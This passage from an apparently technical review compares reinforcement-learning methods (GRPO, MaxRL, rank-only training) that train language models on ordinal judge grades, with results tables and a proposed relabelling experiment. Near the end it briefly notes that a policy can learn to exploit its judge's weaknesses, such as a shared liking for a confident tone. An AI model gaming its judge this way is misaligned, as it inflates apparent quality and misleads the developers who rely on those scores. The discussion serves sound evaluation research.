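| | Split, MaxRL style | 16.3% | 57.2% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 12.2% | 55.3% | 65.2% |
| | Split, GRPO style | 13.0% | 56.4% | 65.2% |
| | MaxRL | 11.7% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| | Split, MaxRL style | 13.3% | 56.0% | 66.4% |

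The largest relative gain is on FACTS, from 14.2 to 16.3 per cent, but IFEval fell from 66.1 to 64.4 in the same setting. The improved FACTS score is still below the 19.0 per cent of ordinary GRPO. The gains against GRPO are between 0 and 1.3 points. They are mostly in the same direction, which is encouraging, but Patel and colleagues trained each version only once and give no error bars.

The weights don't clearly account for the gains either. With equal weights, the 7-billion-parameter policy scored higher on AlpacaEval (59.3 per cent) than with the Gini-Median weights, but slightly lower on the other two tests. Since equal weights barely change the advantages within a group, that gain may come from rescaling across the batch, or from chance.

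### Methods that need a true zero

MaxRL depends on the numerical values of the grades even more than GRPO does. It divides by the mean grade, which makes sense only if a grade of zero means no quality at all, as on a ratio scale. A scale from 1 to 10 has no such point. Two answers graded 1 and 2 get advantages of −0.33 and 0.33, while two graded 8 and 9 get −0.06 and 0.06, so the same one-point difference counts almost six times as much in the first pair. If the developer had numbered the same ten grades from 0 to 9, it would count 15 times as much.

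Splitting the grade into yes-or-no questions fixes this. The mean for each question is the share of answers that pass, so a mean of zero means that none passed. Both pairs of answers then get −1 and 1, whichever number the scale starts from. This may be why the split raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's AlpacaEval score by four points over MaxRL but by only about one over GRPO. The smaller policy doesn't show the same pattern.

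The choice of baseline also matters for another experiment by Patel and colleagues. They had the judge grade every answer 8, 16 or 32 times and used the most common grade as the reward. This is a sensible way to combine ordinal grades, because the most common grade stays the same however the grades are numbered, while an average depends on the numbers assigned to them. MaxRL's score on AlpacaEval peaked at 54.6 per cent with 16 grades per answer. The Gini-Median version scored 57.2 per cent with a single grade and 59.8 per cent with 32.

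Ordinary GRPO scored 56.9 per cent with a single grade, which also beats MaxRL with any number of votes. Patel and colleagues didn't test GRPO with repeated grades, so although a better algorithm seems to save a lot of grading here, we can't tell from this experiment whether splitting a grade is better than voting when the baseline is sound.

Multiplying by a score also requires a true zero. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write plans for programs. A second model, which stays fixed during training, turns each plan into code, and tests check the code. A scorer trained on rubric grades rates the plan itself from 0 to 1. The researchers also measured each plan's "uplift" by having the second model write the program three times with the plan and three times without it, then comparing success rates.

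They combined these signals in several ways to train Qwen2.5-7B. With test results alone as the reward, 52.28 per cent of the final programs were correct. Adding the rubric score lowered this to 51.55 per cent, while adding the rubric score multiplied by the uplift raised it to 54.89 per cent. Both rubric runs used the same scorer, so how the score enters the reward can matter as much as whether it is included.

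Multiplying a plan's score by its uplift requires strong assumptions about the numbers. A plan with a score of 0.9 and an uplift of one third earns 0.3, the same as a plan with a score of 0.3 and an uplift of 1. If the scorer had given every plan 0.1 more, the second plan would earn more, 0.40 against 0.33. With a plain sum, adding the same constant to every score would change nothing under GRPO. The product also penalizes a high-scoring plan more than a low-scoring one for the same negative uplift.

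The rubric score may not have contributed to the gain. Measuring uplift takes three extra attempts per plan, which makes the test results less noisy. Han and colleagues didn't try adding uplift without the score, so the gain may come entirely from the extra attempts. They averaged the main results over three training runs but reported no error bars, so the small loss from adding the plain score could be due to chance.

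### The same rewards with and without amounts

The ranks and rewards in these experiments also differ in other ways, so none of them measures what a policy loses when it learns from order alone. Yu isolates that loss using simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft or making a robot run, where a formula supplies the true reward. One algorithm receives the rewards themselves, while the other is told only which of two attempts earned more from a given moment on. Both assign credit at the same time steps.

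Yu trained every version ten times and fixed the tests in advance. Two methods counted as equivalent if the results ruled out a difference larger than 10 per cent of GRPO's improvement over a random policy. The table gives final returns with 95 per cent confidence intervals, and higher is better:

| Task | Order only | GRPO with amounts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 262 ± 4 | 252 ± 13 | Equivalent |
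| HalfCheetah | 1481 ± 162 | 1622 ± 208 | Inconclusive |
| Hopper | 1881 ± 414 | 1914 ± 417 | Inconclusive |
| Acrobot | −128 ± 94 | −129 ± 93 | Inconclusive |

No difference was significant, but in three of the four tasks the runs varied too much, even with ten runs each, to tell whether there was one. This is a reason for caution about the language-model experiments, which often use a single run per method.

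On HalfCheetah, PPO reached a return of 4488, about three times that of the method that used only order. GRPO used the reward amounts, as PPO did, but reached only 1622, so most of the order-only method's deficit must have another cause. PPO also trains a second network to predict how good each situation is, which neither of the other two methods does. When Yu trained such a network from comparisons alone, the return rose from 1481 to 2196, still about half of PPO's.

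Yu also tested how errors in the comparisons affect training. Reversing a random 25 per cent of them cut the return on LunarLander from 262 to 70. When the same share of errors fell mostly on nearly equal attempts, the return was 258. These results suggest that a judge that errs mainly on close pairs does little harm, but one that also gets clear cases wrong could ruin a training run.

### A real judge in the loop

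Yu also trained a lander with a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, as the judge. The lander had to finish on the left half of the pad, a requirement that the usual reward formula doesn't include. Every 20 steps, the model ranked written descriptions of how the attempts continued, with ties allowed.

Before training, the judge chose the left landing over the right one in 98 per cent of test pairs, but the lander crashed every time in all five training runs. The test pairs compared landings, which the policy wasn't yet producing. Early in training nearly all attempts are crashes, and the descriptions left out speed and leg contact, so the judge could hardly distinguish a near-landing from a violent impact.

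With better descriptions, 99 per cent of the attempts that didn't crash ended on the left, compared with 52 per cent for PPO with the usual reward. But only 27 per cent of all attempts landed successfully, and this share varied widely between the five runs. With error-free comparisons, 92 per cent landed successfully. On pairs of similar crashes, the judge was still right only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

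The judge's feedback therefore added a goal that the formula lacked, but it worked poorly for training the basic skill. We don't know whether grades would have worked better, because Yu didn't train a lander on them. The practical lesson for developers is to test the judge on answers from the policy at the start of training, and again as the policy improves.

### How the designs compare

| Experiment | Source of the training signal | Ties | Evaluation | Training runs per version |
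|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GOPO* | Trained reward model | No rule | GPT-5, and a program for instruction following | One; error bars for generated answers only |
| Patel and colleagues | Rubric grades from 1 to 10 | Equal grades get equal advantages | Gemini models, and a program for instruction following | One; no error bars |
| Wang and colleagues | Comparisons by a trained judge | Judge can't declare them | Other language models, and reasoning tests | One; no error bars |
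| Han and colleagues | Program tests and a scorer trained on rubric grades | Equal rewards get equal advantages | Program tests | Three in the main results; no error bars |
| Yu, control tasks | Order of true rewards | Count as zero | True reward | Ten; confidence intervals |
| Yu, real judge | Rankings by a language model | Allowed | Landings and their position | Five; confidence intervals |

Only Patel and colleagues trained directly on whole-number grades that a judge chooses after reading a rubric, and their method keeps the spacing between those grades. The experiments that discard spacing started from reward models, comparisons or true rewards instead of rubric grades.

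All of these studies evaluated their policies with something other than the judge used in training. This matters because a policy can learn to exploit its judge's weaknesses. A separate evaluator offers less protection if it is also a language model, since both models may give higher grades to the same confident tone.

### Relabelling the same grades

A more direct experiment would keep the judge, its grades and the algorithm fixed and change only the numbers that stand for the grades. If the grades are merely ordinal, every relabelling in the same order is equally legitimate, and the developer can train one policy on each. For the four answers graded 2, 7, 8 and 9, five versions would look like this under standard GRPO:

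| Version | Numbers used | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Original grades | 2, 7, 8, 9 | −1.67, 0.19, 0.56, 0.93 |
| Doubled, plus 3 | 7, 17, 19, 21 | −1.67, 0.19, 0.56, 0.93 |
| Squared | 4, 49, 64, 81 | −1.59, −0.02, 0.51, 1.10 |
| 100 minus the squared distance from 11 | 19, 84, 91, 96 | −1.72, 0.37, 0.59, 0.75 |
| Ranks | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Squaring widens the steps between high grades, and the fourth version widens those between low grades. Doubling and adding 3 is an affine change, so it should not affect GRPO. That version is a control, so any difference between its results and those of the original grades comes from chance or a programming error.

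Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages have an average square of 1 in all five versions. This avoids the unequal step sizes that were the problem with *GOPO*'s comparison. With an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the developer would have to match the size of the advantages by hand. Relabelling also preserves ties, provided that tied answers get their average rank in the last version. The same groups would therefore drop out in every version, because all the grades within them are equal.

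Before any training, the developer should grade a few thousand groups of answers and recalculate their advantages under each version. In groups with only one or two different grades, the spacing has no effect. If most groups are like this because the judge bunches its grades, the five policies would probably turn out alike, and the experiment would provide little evidence about judges that use more of the scale.

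The training would take a lot of computing time but is feasible. One run by Patel and colleagues took seven to nine hours on eight H100 processors, so five versions with ten runs each would take about 350 to 450 hours on the same hardware. Since ten runs were too few in three of Yu's four tasks, the developer should use the first few to estimate how much the results vary, and decide in advance how small a difference to treat as no difference.

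Squaring the grades increases the relative reward for excellent answers, so it should produce a policy that takes more risks. The fourth version should produce a more cautious one. In addition to measuring average quality, the evaluation should therefore have a judge from another model family and people who know the subject count dangerous and excellent answers separately. The developer could also calculate every policy's average under all the versions. If the spacing matters, each policy should tend to outperform the others under the version it was trained with.

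If experts preferred the policy trained on squared grades, that would show that spacing matters in practice and that the original numbers were a poor choice for this task. Cubed grades might do even better, though, so the result would not establish that squared grades measure quality on an interval scale. If all the policies were equivalent, the developer could ignore spacing for this judge and this kind of prompt, even though the grades might still be only ordinal.
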